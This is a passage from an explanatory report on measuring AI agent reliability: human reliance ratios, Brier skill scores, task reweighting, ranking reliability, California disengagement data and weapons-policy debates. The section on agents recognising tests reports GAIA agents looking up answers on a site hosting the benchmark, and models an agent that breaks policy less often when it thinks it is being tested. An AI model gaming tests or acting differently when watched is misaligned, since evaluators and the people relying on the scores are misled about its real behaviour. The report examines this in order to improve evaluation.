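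Each review had only two possible labels, so an RSR of 72% means that people switched to wrong advice 28% of the time. They switched to right advice about as often, 30% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues interpret the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the similar rates show that people were mostly just reluctant to switch. With explanations, people switched to right advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time. That larger gap is better evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

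A later experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), found that explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points overall, but not by helping people catch errors. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

If people never change an answer that the AI agrees with, the two ratios also determine a team's accuracy on a two-option task:

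$$P(\text{team right})=P(\text{both right})+P(\text{only AI right})\times\text{RAIR}+P(\text{only person right})\times\text{RSR}.$$

The hotel experiment shows how much a team's accuracy depends on the mix of cases. The AI was normally right on 86% of reviews, but the experimenters chose a set on which it was right half the time. People who used the AI without explanations were right 54% of the time. If they had relied on it in the same way at its normal accuracy, and their errors were unrelated to its errors, they would have been right about 65% of the time.

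### Too much reliance or the wrong kind

A clerk can follow the agent too often, or follow it on the wrong requests. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the two. They define the reliance level as the chance that she follows the AI when the two disagree, then compare four average payoffs:

- $R_\varnothing$, from always following whichever of the two is better overall
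- $R$, from the best possible choice between the two answers in each case, given the available information
- $R^m$, from the best possible choices by someone who has to follow the AI as often as she does
- $B$, from her actual decisions.

The two losses are

$$\text{reliance loss}=\frac{R-R^m}{R-R_\varnothing},\qquad \text{discrimination loss}=\frac{R^m-B}{R-R_\varnothing}.$$

In the earlier count of 1,000 requests, the clerk and agent disagree on 220, and the agent is right on 180 of those. Always following the agent gives 900 right decisions. If the available information were enough to settle every disagreement correctly, the best possible total would be 940. Here are three clerks with different habits:

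| What she does in the 220 disagreements | RAIR | RSR | Right decisions | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the agent | 1 | 0 | 900 | 1 | 0 |
| Follows it on 180, chosen at random | 0.82 | 0.18 | 875 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Follows it on 200, including all 180 where it is right | 1 | 0.50 | 920 | 0.5 | 0 |

The clerk who chooses at random follows the agent exactly as often as she should, but she does worse than if she had never thought about the requests. Training her to trust the agent either more or less would not address the problem.

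Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used questions from a law-school admission test. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance only a little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

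The size of that loss depends on $R$, which is hard to estimate when every question is different. The main figures overestimate $R$ because they are based on an ideal decision-maker who has in effect learned from the data which answer was right each time. Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious estimate supports the same conclusions.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that ten used a traditional definition, which counts accepting any wrong advice as over-reliance. Another ten followed Schemmer and colleagues, who exclude cases where the person was already wrong. Suppose the refund clerk overrules the agent on all 40 requests where she knows better. Her RSR is a perfect 1, but she accepts the agent's other 60 errors, so under the traditional definition she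 over-relies in 60% of the cases where the agent is wrong. Those 60 errors reach customers and make up 6% of all decisions.

Questionnaires are a poor substitute for either measure. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on the AI explained only 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice.

### The average team

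Experiments on many kinds of team show roughly what to expect. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It used Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average performances in units of their standard deviation. On average, teams did better than people alone ($g=0.64$) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone ($g=-0.23$).

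That work covered mostly older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), by the same three researchers, covers generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier work. It uses AI agents to find papers and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, teams again did better than people alone ($g=0.53$). Only 171 results, from 54 experiments, also included the AI's performance on its own, and on these the teams did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone ($g=-0.35$). Without eight outlying experiments, the shortfall was 0.20.

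The comparison is slightly unfair to teams because it sets them against the better of two noisy averages, which tends to be too high. If people, AI and teams were all equally good and an experiment had 50 observations of each, this bias would produce an apparent shortfall of about 0.08, which is too small to explain the whole result. The extraction may also contain errors, since the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves.

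These averages are a poor forecast for any particular team. In the 2026 analysis, about 93% of the variation between results came from real differences between the experiments, not from sampling error. Teams improved more on people working alone when the AI was the stronger partner, and came closer to beating the better partner working alone when they divided the work. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as exploratory, because studies that differ in one respect usually differ in others. A shop could use the patterns to decide what to try, but it would still have to measure its own team's results.

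### Practice, habit and new versions

A measurement of the desk can also go out of date, because practice may improve the result if the clerk finds out which decisions were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 2024 meta-analysis and found that teams tended to do better in studies where people learned how their decisions had turned out. Teams given both explanations and this feedback tended to beat both partners, while teams given explanations without feedback tended to fall short. The comparison is between different studies, so it doesn't prove that feedback caused the difference.

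The clerk at the refund desk gets uneven feedback. A customer may complain if the desk refuses a valid claim, but probably won't if it pays them by mistake. The clerk could therefore get better at noticing wrong refusals while learning nothing about wrong payments.

She may also check less as she gets used to the agent being right. If the agent gets 10% of requests wrong and the share of those errors that she catches falls from 40% to 20%, the desk's error rate rises from 6% to 8%, even though the agent's own test scores don't change. To have a good chance of noticing that fall, the shop would need about 80 of the agent's errors from each period, so an auditor would have to check about 800 requests each time.

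When an update makes the clerk's expectations out of date, as with the €40 rule, the desk's results can get worse too. With the careful clerk, the desk is wrong on 2% of requests. Suppose a new version of the agent fixes the foreign-currency orders but introduces errors on 6% of requests, all in euros. The clerk still checks foreign currency and accepts the rest:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
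| Agent's error rate | 10% | 6% |
| Share of its errors that the clerk catches | 80% | 0% |
| Desk's error rate | 2% | 6% |

Although the agent has improved, the desk is now three times as likely to be wrong. If the shop had applied the clerk's old catch rate to the new version, it would have forecast an error rate of 1.2%. A useful check before an update is the share of requests the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Here that share is 840 out of 900, or 93%, and the clerk has no reason to expect errors on the other 60.

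There is little evidence on how quickly people adjust. Yu and colleagues couldn't tell whether their radiologists learned to use the AI better, because they had randomised the order of the conditions. Raees and Papangelis found that most reliance studies measure one-off interactions and rarely follow people as they or the system change.

### Few operators, and people who know they are being tested

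A shop with five clerks can audit thousands of decisions and still know little about how much clerks differ in general. If clerks' error rates follow a bell curve, a standard deviation estimated from five clerks has a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. With 140 clerks, the interval would be about 0.9 to 1.1 times the estimate. Auditing more decisions per clerk gives a more precise estimate of each clerk's error rate, but it doesn't narrow these intervals, which depend on the number of clerks.

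Too few requests per clerk cause the opposite problem, making clerks appear to differ when they don't. If ten clerks all have a true error rate of 6% and the auditor checks 100 decisions by each, the best and worst measured error rates will typically differ by about seven percentage points.

People may also work differently during a test. A clerk who knows the shop has planted errors will probably look harder, and one who finds errors in half the proposals, as participants did in the hotel experiment, has more reason to doubt the next one. Auditing ordinary decisions afterwards reduces this effect, but the audit has to include proposals the clerk accepted, since those contain the errors she missed.

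Most of the available results come from people who don't do the work for a living. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people recruited on crowdwork sites gained less from AI than other participants did. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 76 studies of teams with autonomous agents, and most of those studies took place in laboratories.

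Even a precise score for a real desk applies only to the people who worked there. If another trusting clerk replaces the careful one, the desk's error rate rises from 6% to 10%, even though the agent and the requests stay the same.

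## Comparing scores across deployments

Suppose the shop runs refund desks at two sites, each with its own clerks and customers, and head office wants to know where the agent's results are easier to forecast. At site A, the agent is right on 95% of requests, and the forecaster gives it a 95% chance of being right on every request. At site B, the agent is right on only 60%, but the forecaster can partly predict which requests the agent will get wrong.

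| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's success rate | 95% | 60% |
| Brier score of the forecasts | 0.0475 | 0.12 |
| Brier score for always forecasting the site's success rate | 0.0475 | 0.24 |
| Skill score | 0 | 0.5 |

The Brier score, the mean squared error of the forecasts, favours site A. The skill score favours site B.

### Skill scores and their baselines

If $B$ is the forecaster's Brier score and $B_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a simple baseline forecast, the skill score is

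$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{B}{B_{\text{ref}}}.$$

The Brier skill score is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts no better than the baseline, and negative for worse ones. The usual baseline always forecasts the overall success rate $p$, so its Brier score is $B_{\text{ref}}=p(1-p)$.

Site A's low Brier score comes entirely from the agent's success rate, since the forecaster cannot tell which 5% of requests will go wrong. The forecaster at site B might give 64% of requests an 86% chance of success and the other 36% a 14% chance. If her forecasts are well calibrated and a clerk checks the doubtful group, he will see 31 of the 40 errors in every 100 requests, leaving nine, compared with five at site A with no checking. Site B has the better forecaster, but head office may still prefer site A's results.

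The same problem affects published scores. Rabanser and colleagues' predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score, so anyone can convert it to a skill score using the agent's accuracy. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists two agents with a predictability of 0.80, one with 79.2% accuracy and the other with 62.8%. Both have a Brier score of about 0.20, but their baselines are 0.165 and 0.234, so their skill scores are about −0.21 and 0.14. Of the 15 agents on the page, only two clearly forecast better than a constant forecast of their own success rate would, one does roughly as well, and the other 12 do worse.

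The agent with 62.8% accuracy is OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a higher predictability score for it on τ-bench, 0.844, but its accuracy is also higher there, at 79.5%. Its skill score on τ-bench is 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero with so few runs. GPT-5.5 therefore looks more predictable on τ-bench by the raw score but less predictable by the skill score.

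Skill scores can also mislead when sites are pooled. If head office pools equal numbers of requests from sites A and B, the overall success rate is 77.5%, the baseline score is 0.174 and the forecasters' average score is 0.084. The pooled skill is 0.52, higher than at either site. Part of that skill comes from knowing which site a request belongs to, which doesn't help a clerk who works at only one of them. Someone who knew only each site's success rate would have a pooled skill of 0.18 and no skill at either site.

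The baseline should also be a forecast that somebody could have made at the time. Suppose the success rate was 95% last month and falls to 85% this month. A forecaster who scores 0.130 this month has a skill of 0.05 against last month's rate but −0.02 against this month's rate, which nobody knew in advance.

When the agent rarely fails, the baseline score is so small that a few forecasts can change the result. Suppose the agent is right on 495 of 500 requests and the forecaster says 99% for all but three of them. If she says 50% for those three and the agent gets them right, her skill drops from 0 to −0.15. At a site with a 60% success rate, lowering three forecasts by the same amount, from 60% to 11%, on requests the agent gets right would reduce her skill by only about 0.016.

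### Reweighting to a common mix of tasks

Two sites can also have different scores because they handle different work. Suppose the forecasts at both sites have an average error of 0.05 on simple refunds and 0.20 on disputed ones. A site where 90% of refunds are simple scores 0.065, and a site with equal numbers of each scores 0.125.

The remedy is to calculate the score for each kind of task and average these scores using the same weights at every site. If $B_k$ is the site's score on tasks of kind $k$ and $w_k$ is that kind's share of the common mix, the reweighted score is

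$$B^*=\sum_k w_k B_k .$$

This can reverse a comparison. In the next example, desk D has better forecasts than desk C on both kinds of refund but a worse overall score, because half of its refunds are disputed.

| | Desk C | Desk D |
|---|---|---|
| Simple refunds | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Disputed refunds | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Desk's own mix, simple/disputed | 90/10 | 50/50 |
| Score on its own mix | 0.078 | 0.125 |
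| Score on a 70/30 mix | 0.114 | 0.095 |

To compare skill scores, an evaluator has to reweight the baseline as well.

Reweighting makes a score less precise when a site has few cases of a type that has a large weight in the common mix. If 100 of desk C's 1,000 refunds are disputed and head office chooses a 50/50 mix of disputed and undisputed refunds, those 100 make up half of the score. If errors are equally variable for both types, the reweighted score is only about as precise as one from 360 refunds that already had the chosen mix.

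Reweighting fails altogether if a site has no cases of some kind. Suppose desk D sends all its disputed refunds to head office. Its score on them could be anything from 0 to 1, so its score on the 70/30 mix could be anything from 0.035 to 0.335. Head office can limit the comparison to simple refunds, or give desk D some disputed ones as a test. It could also use desk C's score on disputed refunds, but that assumes the two desks handle them equally well.

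The choice of common task mix can decide the ranking when each system is better at a different kind of task. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares the success rates of language-model agents on tasks of different lengths. Qwen3 30B slightly outperformed Llama 3.3 70B on short tasks (75.8% against 74.7%) but was 20 percentage points behind on very long ones. In a mix of only these two lengths, Llama would be ahead once about 5% of tasks were very long. GLM-4.5 Air, the leader on short tasks, came fourth on very long ones. A manager choosing an agent for one site should therefore use that site's mix, even if head office uses a different one to compare sites.

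Reweighting also corrects only for differences the evaluator has recorded. If cases labelled "disputed" usually involve a €20 parcel at one desk and a €2,000 television at the other, the two desks still do different work within the same category.

### Separating the effects of system, task, operator and site

Even after reweighting, a difference between two agents' scores may depend on the tasks, clerks or sites in the comparison. In their September 2026 review of AI reliability engineering, Pan and colleagues recommend an analysis of variance components and cite work by Srinivasan that applies it to agents. The method splits the variation in scores into parts due to the agent, task, operator, site and their combinations.

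Differences between sites matter most for a ranking when they affect some agents more than others, which statisticians call an interaction between agent and site. If agent 1 does better at site A and agent 2 does better at site B, the ranking depends on which sites the evaluator happened to choose. If site B just has difficult customers who lower every agent's score by the same amount, the order of the agents doesn't change.

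Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the method to public benchmark results. They were interested in scaffolds, the software that gives a language model its tools, keeps track of its work and turns its output into actions. With sites in place of scaffolds, and the same $n_t$ test requests at each of $n_s$ sites, their formula for the reliability of a ranking becomes

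$$\text{ranking reliability}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{agent}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{agent}}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{agent}\times\text{task}}}{n_t}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{agent}\times\text{site}}}{n_s}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{n_t n_s}} .$$

Each $\sigma^2$ is a variance. The result is the squared correlation between the agents' measured scores and the scores they would get with unlimited tasks and sites, so it runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the four variances, in the order of the formula, are 4, 20, 4 and 80:

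| Sites | Requests per site | Total runs per agent | Ranking reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 25 | 200 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 100 | 800 | 0.83 |

Spreading the original 200 runs over eight sites raises the reliability more than making ten times as many requests at the same two sites. With two sites, no number of requests could bring it above 0.67, because more requests don't reduce the interaction between agent and site.

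Hardy and colleagues found the same limit in real data. Their main dataset has 29,923 runs from nine benchmarks, with 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting the same model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. When they ranked complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular scaffold, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994. When they ranked the models themselves, it was between 0.148 and 0.841. An unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark that already had 300 tasks, reliability would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153.

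A shop buying a finished product needs a ranking of complete systems, so it wants the scores to include the scaffold's effect. A regulator who wants to know whether a model will stay ahead in other companies' software needs a ranking of the models themselves. Results that are good evidence for the shop can therefore be poor evidence for the regulator.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two randomly chosen scaffolds would agree on the order of the models. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. These estimates are rough, since each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web is 0.004 to 0.577.

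Two scaffolds can rank models in the same order and still give them different scores. If a new scaffold helps every model equally, the ranking stays the same, but the old scores are too low to serve as forecasts. Princeton's page for *CORE-Bench Hard*, the benchmark with the highest agreement between scaffolds, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in a newer scaffold than in the one the Princeton group had used, especially after the group corrected some grading errors. The group then declared the benchmark solved. Hardy and colleagues likewise found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark. A threshold such as "at least 90% correct" depends on the score, so a reliable ranking isn't enough to apply it.

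Their data didn't include operators or sites in the sense used here. An evaluator who adds them needs a design in which agents, operators and sites overlap. If site A uses agent 1 with one clerk and site B uses agent 2 with another clerk, a difference in results could come from the agent, the clerk, the site or any combination, and more data from the same arrangement won't show which. Hardy and colleagues warn that statistical software may still produce an estimate in such a case, but the estimate will come from the model's assumptions. Running both agents at both sites would separate the agent's effect from the site's. Separating the clerk's effect from the site's requires several clerks at each site, or clerks who work at both.

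Testing on more benchmarks need not cost more. For rankings meant to hold across different kinds of work, Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. The full set of runs cost more than $47,000, but they estimate that a balanced set of about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144 and still reach 0.71. The projection assumes that the benchmarks are similarly informative and that adding one has no setup cost. Setting up a refund desk to test an agent is expensive, so the balance may be different for a shop.

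### Checking that the metric means the same thing

Reweighting and variance components both assume that a score of 0.10 means the same thing at every site. Psychologists call this assumption measurement invariance, and an evaluator can test it in stages.

An evaluator can first check the arithmetic by running every site's scoring software on one shared log, which should give identical results. Sites using different versions of a formula can score the same runs differently. For example, the Princeton group's correction to the outcome consistency formula changed the score for four successes in five runs from 0 to 0.36.

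An evaluator can give the auditors from each site the same decisions to judge, to check whether they define success the same way. Suppose the agent is right on 95% of requests at both sites and the forecaster always says 95%, but site B's auditors also count a correct refund as a failure if it arrives late. If 10% of correct refunds arrive late, the measured success rate at site B falls to 85.5% and the Brier score rises from 0.048 to 0.133, even though the agent and the forecasts are the same at both sites.

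Comparisons also need to account for how questions and scales are worded. Rabanser and colleagues worded their confidence question differently on the two benchmarks. On GAIA, they asked the agent to consider whether it had verified its answer through several sources, and on τ-bench, whether it had been able to complete all the necessary steps. A difference in calibration between the benchmarks could therefore come partly from the wording. In their safety analysis, a language model rated the severity of errors from 0 to 10. Its instructions described 6 to 8 as "high", but the published metric classifies that range as medium. A reader comparing "high-severity" errors with another organisation's figures needs to know which scale applies.

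Finally, she can look for kinds of request that behave differently at one site. Suppose the same agent handles 100 shared test requests of each kind at both sites, and each site's clerks and auditors treat them as usual:

| Kind of request | Success at site A | Success at site B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong size | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Late delivery | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Damaged item | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
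| Foreign currency | 60% | 20% | 40 points |

Site B is generally 10 points behind, which could be a real difference in performance. The gap on foreign-currency orders is four times as large, and chance would typically move it by only about six points. Site B's auditors may be using a different exchange rate, or its agent may lack access to the right one. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, so someone has to read the cases. Until then, it would be safer to compare the sites without foreign-currency orders and report those separately.

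A test like this can miss a problem that affects every kind of request equally. If site B's auditors are stricter about everything, the site will look worse, and only the shared audit would reveal that their strictness is the reason.

### From a test to real use

A laboratory test is one more site, and the people who use its score usually want to forecast results somewhere else. When the field score turns out worse, an evaluator can split the difference into a part due to the new mix of tasks and a part due to worse forecasts on the same kinds of task:

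$$B_{\text{field}}-B_{\text{test}}=\underbrace{\sum_k (w_k^{\text{field}}-w_k^{\text{test}})\,B_k^{\text{test}}}_{\text{different mix}}+\underbrace{\sum_k w_k^{\text{field}}\,(B_k^{\text{field}}-B_k^{\text{test}})}_{\text{different error on the same kind}} .$$

Suppose 90% of the refunds in the test were simple and the rest were disputed, with errors of 0.05 and 0.20 as before, giving a score of 0.065. In use, half of the refunds are disputed, the errors are 0.07 and 0.24, and the score is 0.155. The change in mix accounts for 0.06 of the 0.09 increase, and the shop could have forecast that part if it had known what its customers would ask for. The other 0.03 comes from the higher errors on both kinds of refund, where the test results failed to transfer.

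Scores don't always transfer well even between two benchmarks. GPT-5.5 has the second-highest overall reliability of 15 agents on τ-bench but ranks eighth on GAIA. Princeton's consistency scores for GPT-5.5 are 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. A buyer who saw only the τ-bench airline results would expect the agent to behave far more consistently on open-ended research than it did on GAIA.

Combining several tests may help. Hardy and colleagues estimated the part of each model's performance that persisted across their nine benchmarks, then compared the resulting ranking with those from four other benchmarks. They used Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 if they disagree on every pair. It averaged 0.789 for their estimate and 0.463 for a simple average of benchmark scores, which means agreement on about 89% and 73% of pairs if there are no ties.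 However, three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, and all four outside benchmarks were tests of agents rather than records of real use.

Evidence from real use is much scarcer. Princeton's *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response to draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes its findings as preliminary. It also describes them as consistent with a growing number of field reports of agents doing worse in use than on benchmarks. Such reports may well overstate the gap, because people have more reason to write about an agent that fails than about one that performs as expected.

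### Self-driving cars in California

California's records of self-driving tests include both failures and how much the cars drove. Companies that tested on the state's public roads had to report disengagements, which occur when a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 disengagements from four companies between December 2017 and November 2019.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated monthly change in rate | Scatter around the trend |
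|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% | 2.03 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% | 1.09 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% | 2.99 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% | 1.12 |

Waymo looks worst and Pony AI best by raw count, but Waymo is best per mile and Zoox is worst by a wide margin. The counts mostly reflect how far each company drove, since Waymo's figures imply about 2.7 million miles and Zoox's about 100,000.

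The last column comes closest to measuring predictability. It compares the scatter of the monthly counts around each company's trend with the scatter expected from chance alone, so a value near 1 means that chance could account for about all of the scatter. Zoox had the highest rate of disengagements, but its monthly counts were nearly as regular as chance allows. Waymo's rate was much lower but harder to forecast from mileage and trend. As at the refund desk, a low failure rate was not necessarily a predictable one. However, Pan and colleagues fitted the trends to the same months, so this is not a test of real forecasts.

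Ignoring the extra scatter would also exaggerate the evidence for progress. If all the scatter is assumed to be chance, Waymo's rate seems to fall slightly, with an estimated slope nearly twice its standard error. When Pan and colleagues allowed for the extra scatter, the slope was only 1.3 times its standard error, too little to distinguish from no change. The declines for Cruise and Pony AI remained clear.

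Even the rates per mile are hard to compare. A safety driver who takes over at the first doubt will produce more disengagements than one who waits, and a dangerous manoeuvre that nobody interrupts doesn't count. The monthly totals also combine all kinds of road, so an analyst can't reweight them to a common mix of motorways and city streets.

For AI agents, the available field records are even weaker. Pan and colleagues point out that collections of incidents describe what went wrong but don't record how much the agents were used, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. They suggest recording hours of work or the number of calls to outside software, as California recorded miles.

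### When the system recognises the test

An AI agent may also behave differently in a test because of clues that it is being tested. The Princeton group's audit of its GAIA setup found that agents received the full path of each attached file, which included the benchmark's name. The group has since removed the name from the paths. It also reports many cases in which an agent went straight to a website that hosted a copy of the benchmark and looked up the answers. An agent could hardly do that without having identified the test, and it could not do the same in ordinary work, where no answer file exists.

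Recognition can distort a forecast even if the agent doesn't cheat. Suppose an agent breaks the refund policy on 1% of requests when it takes them for a test and on 5% when it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of test requests, and mistakes 10% of real ones for a test, the measured rate of violations is

$$0.8\times 1\%+0.2\times 5\%=1.8\%,$$

while the rate in use is $0.1\times 1\%+0.9\times 5\%=4.6\%$. A larger test would only measure the 1.8% more precisely. An assessor trained on the test log would learn the same mistaken rate.

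An evaluator could measure the effect of the benchmark's name by running the same requests with and without it in the file location and comparing the results request by request. Comparing the Princeton group's results before and after their corrections would not isolate this effect, because the group closed the routes to the answers at the same time and also repaired a fault that had made agents fail every task with a spreadsheet in a common format.

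Even that experiment would measure the effect of only one clue, since an agent might also recognise the wording of a well-known question. Hiding test requests among real ones avoids more of the clues, but it is risky when the agent can send money. Tests of dangerous abilities can also measure a system that ordinary customers never use. Pan and colleagues note that some evaluations of agents' hacking skills took place with ordinary safeguards reduced or switched off.

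### Overall scores and their weights

A buyer comparing many agents may want one number for each. Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as a plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and note that other uses may call for other weights. The two highest-ranked agents on GAIA show how much depends on that choice:

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.81 | 0.81 |
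| Predictability | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Robustness | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Overall, equal weights | 0.853 | 0.843 |
| Overall, half the weight on robustness | 0.868 | 0.880 |

If the other two weights stay equal to each other, the ranking flips when robustness gets more than about 41% of the total weight. A shop whose customers phrase their requests in many ways could easily justify that weight. The 0.01 difference under equal weights is also small enough that a new set of runs might reverse it.

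Equal weights don't give the components equal influence, because a component on which all the agents score alike can't change their order. On GAIA, predictability runs from 0.49 to 0.84, while consistency and robustness each cover a range of only 0.22, so predictability separates the agents more than either of the others does. It also uses the raw Brier score. If it used the skill score instead, GPT-5.5 would move ahead of the agent in third place, at 0.57 against 0.50. But the skill score has no lower limit, so a single very bad result could outweigh the other two components.

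The overall score doesn't include accuracy, so someone who chooses an agent by that score alone could get one that fails most of its tasks. On GAIA, the fourth-place agent succeeds on 76.2% of tasks and the fifth-place agent on 25.7%, but both have an overall score of 0.82, rounded to two decimals.

Rabanser and colleagues also leave safety out of the overall score, in this case deliberately. They argue that an average would hide rare disasters, so they treat safety as a separate condition that an agent has to meet. In the combined results for both benchmarks, the agent with the second-highest overall score complied with the rules on 94% of tasks, so a shop that required 95% would exclude it, whatever its other scores.

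A public review of the study's preprint, posted on the site PREreview, suggested adding a procedure for choosing the weights, such as a table that sets them for each type of deployment. That would stop a seller from choosing weights after seeing the results, but someone would still have to decide which weights to put in the table.

Another approach is to look for comparisons that hold under any weights. One agent is certain to rank at least as high as another only if it is at least as good on every component. The top agent on GAIA meets this condition against six of the other 14. For the remaining eight, the buyer has to decide which components matter most, and the separate component scores are more useful for that than the average.

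### What a report must state

Pan and colleagues argue that a claim about reliability is valid only with a clear definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence, and that the evidence expires when the system or its conditions change. Hardy and colleagues add that a report should state whether its claim is about a model or a complete system, and whether it is about a ranking or a score. Given these requirements and the problems above, a report of a predictability score should include at least the following. The example is a fictional report from one refund desk.

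| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Target, predictor, horizon and conditions | Whether the agent's proposal is right; a trained assessor; before the agent runs; ordinary weekdays in March |
| System | Versions of the model, scaffold, tools and refund policy, with the date of any change |
| Operators | Five clerks with one to four years' experience, who see each proposal only after the forecast |
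| Definition of success | The proposal follows the written policy; two auditors agreed on 192 of 200 shared cases |
| Formula | Brier score with one squared gap per request, and the version of the scoring software |
| Exposure and sample | 12,400 requests in the month; 2,000 sampled at random; 40 dropped because records were missing |
| Overall result and baseline | 88.75% success; Brier score 0.081; baseline 0.100; skill 0.19 |
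| Result for each kind of task | 1,470 simple refunds with 95% success and a score of 0.045; 490 disputed refunds with 70% success and a score of 0.190 |
| Uncertainty | A 95% interval for each score that allows for repeated runs and for several requests from one customer |
| Test or real use | Real requests; all safeguards on; no mark to show which requests were in the sample |
| Overall score, if any | Every component, the weights, and the date on which the shop chose them |

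With separate results for simple and disputed refunds, a reader can reweight the score to match another desk's mix. Measured against each kind's own success rate, the forecasts have a skill of only 0.05 on simple refunds and 0.10 on disputed ones. Much of the overall skill of 0.19 therefore comes from knowing that disputed refunds go wrong more often. A manager whose desk handles only simple refunds should expect a skill of about 0.05.

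## Showing that a required level has been met

To judge whether the refund desk's score is good enough, the shop needs a required level and a test that the agent could fail, even if the score is fully reported. Diplomats have argued for more than a decade about a similar requirement for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention.

### Demands for predictable weapons

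In a 2020 study, Holland Michel proposed standardized metrics but did not treat the right level of predictability as a constant. He asked what level is appropriate "in any given instance of use" and how anyone could assure it. A single threshold for all weapons is hard to defend because the same error rate can have very different consequences. If a system picks the wrong target 1% of the time, the error may waste a missile over open sea but kill many people in a town. Setting a level for one of his three kinds of predictability would also leave the other two unspecified.

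The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants a ban instead of a graded scale. Its May 2021 recommendations, set out in ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, would expressly rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, which it defines by their effects. All autonomous weapons are unpredictable in another sense, because the user can't determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where (ICRC, 2026). A strict requirement to predict individual strikes could therefore exclude every autonomous weapon, while a requirement to predict overall effects might exclude only some.

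States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member countries and takes decisions by consensus. A group of government experts spent three years on a draft. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's version of December 18, would prohibit the use of a weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited", but does not mention predictability by name. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that some participants wanted earlier wording on predictability, traceability and reliability restored. According to ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a new draft available by July 2026 required that a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets be "adequately predictable and reliable".

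The experts dropped those words in the final week and adopted their report by consensus in early September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) states that the final version has no references to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* also describes opposition from both countries. The group's chair was more positive, telling delegates that the measures against risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

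In November, the member states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The ICRC responded by repeating its call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported.

The December draft contains no failure rate, sample size or confidence level, so whoever applies the rule must decide what "adequately" means. The omission may be deliberate, since a number that suits one weapon would be wrong for another. But it means two states could test the same weapon and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking the rule.

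The US Department of Defense (DoD) has separate guidance for two stages of testing. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers tests during development, and a DoD manual (2024) covers operational tests, which are meant to show how a system performs with its intended users in realistic conditions. Meeting a required level in development tests may be only weak evidence that the system will meet it in operational tests. The think tank CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations.

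### How much a clean record proves

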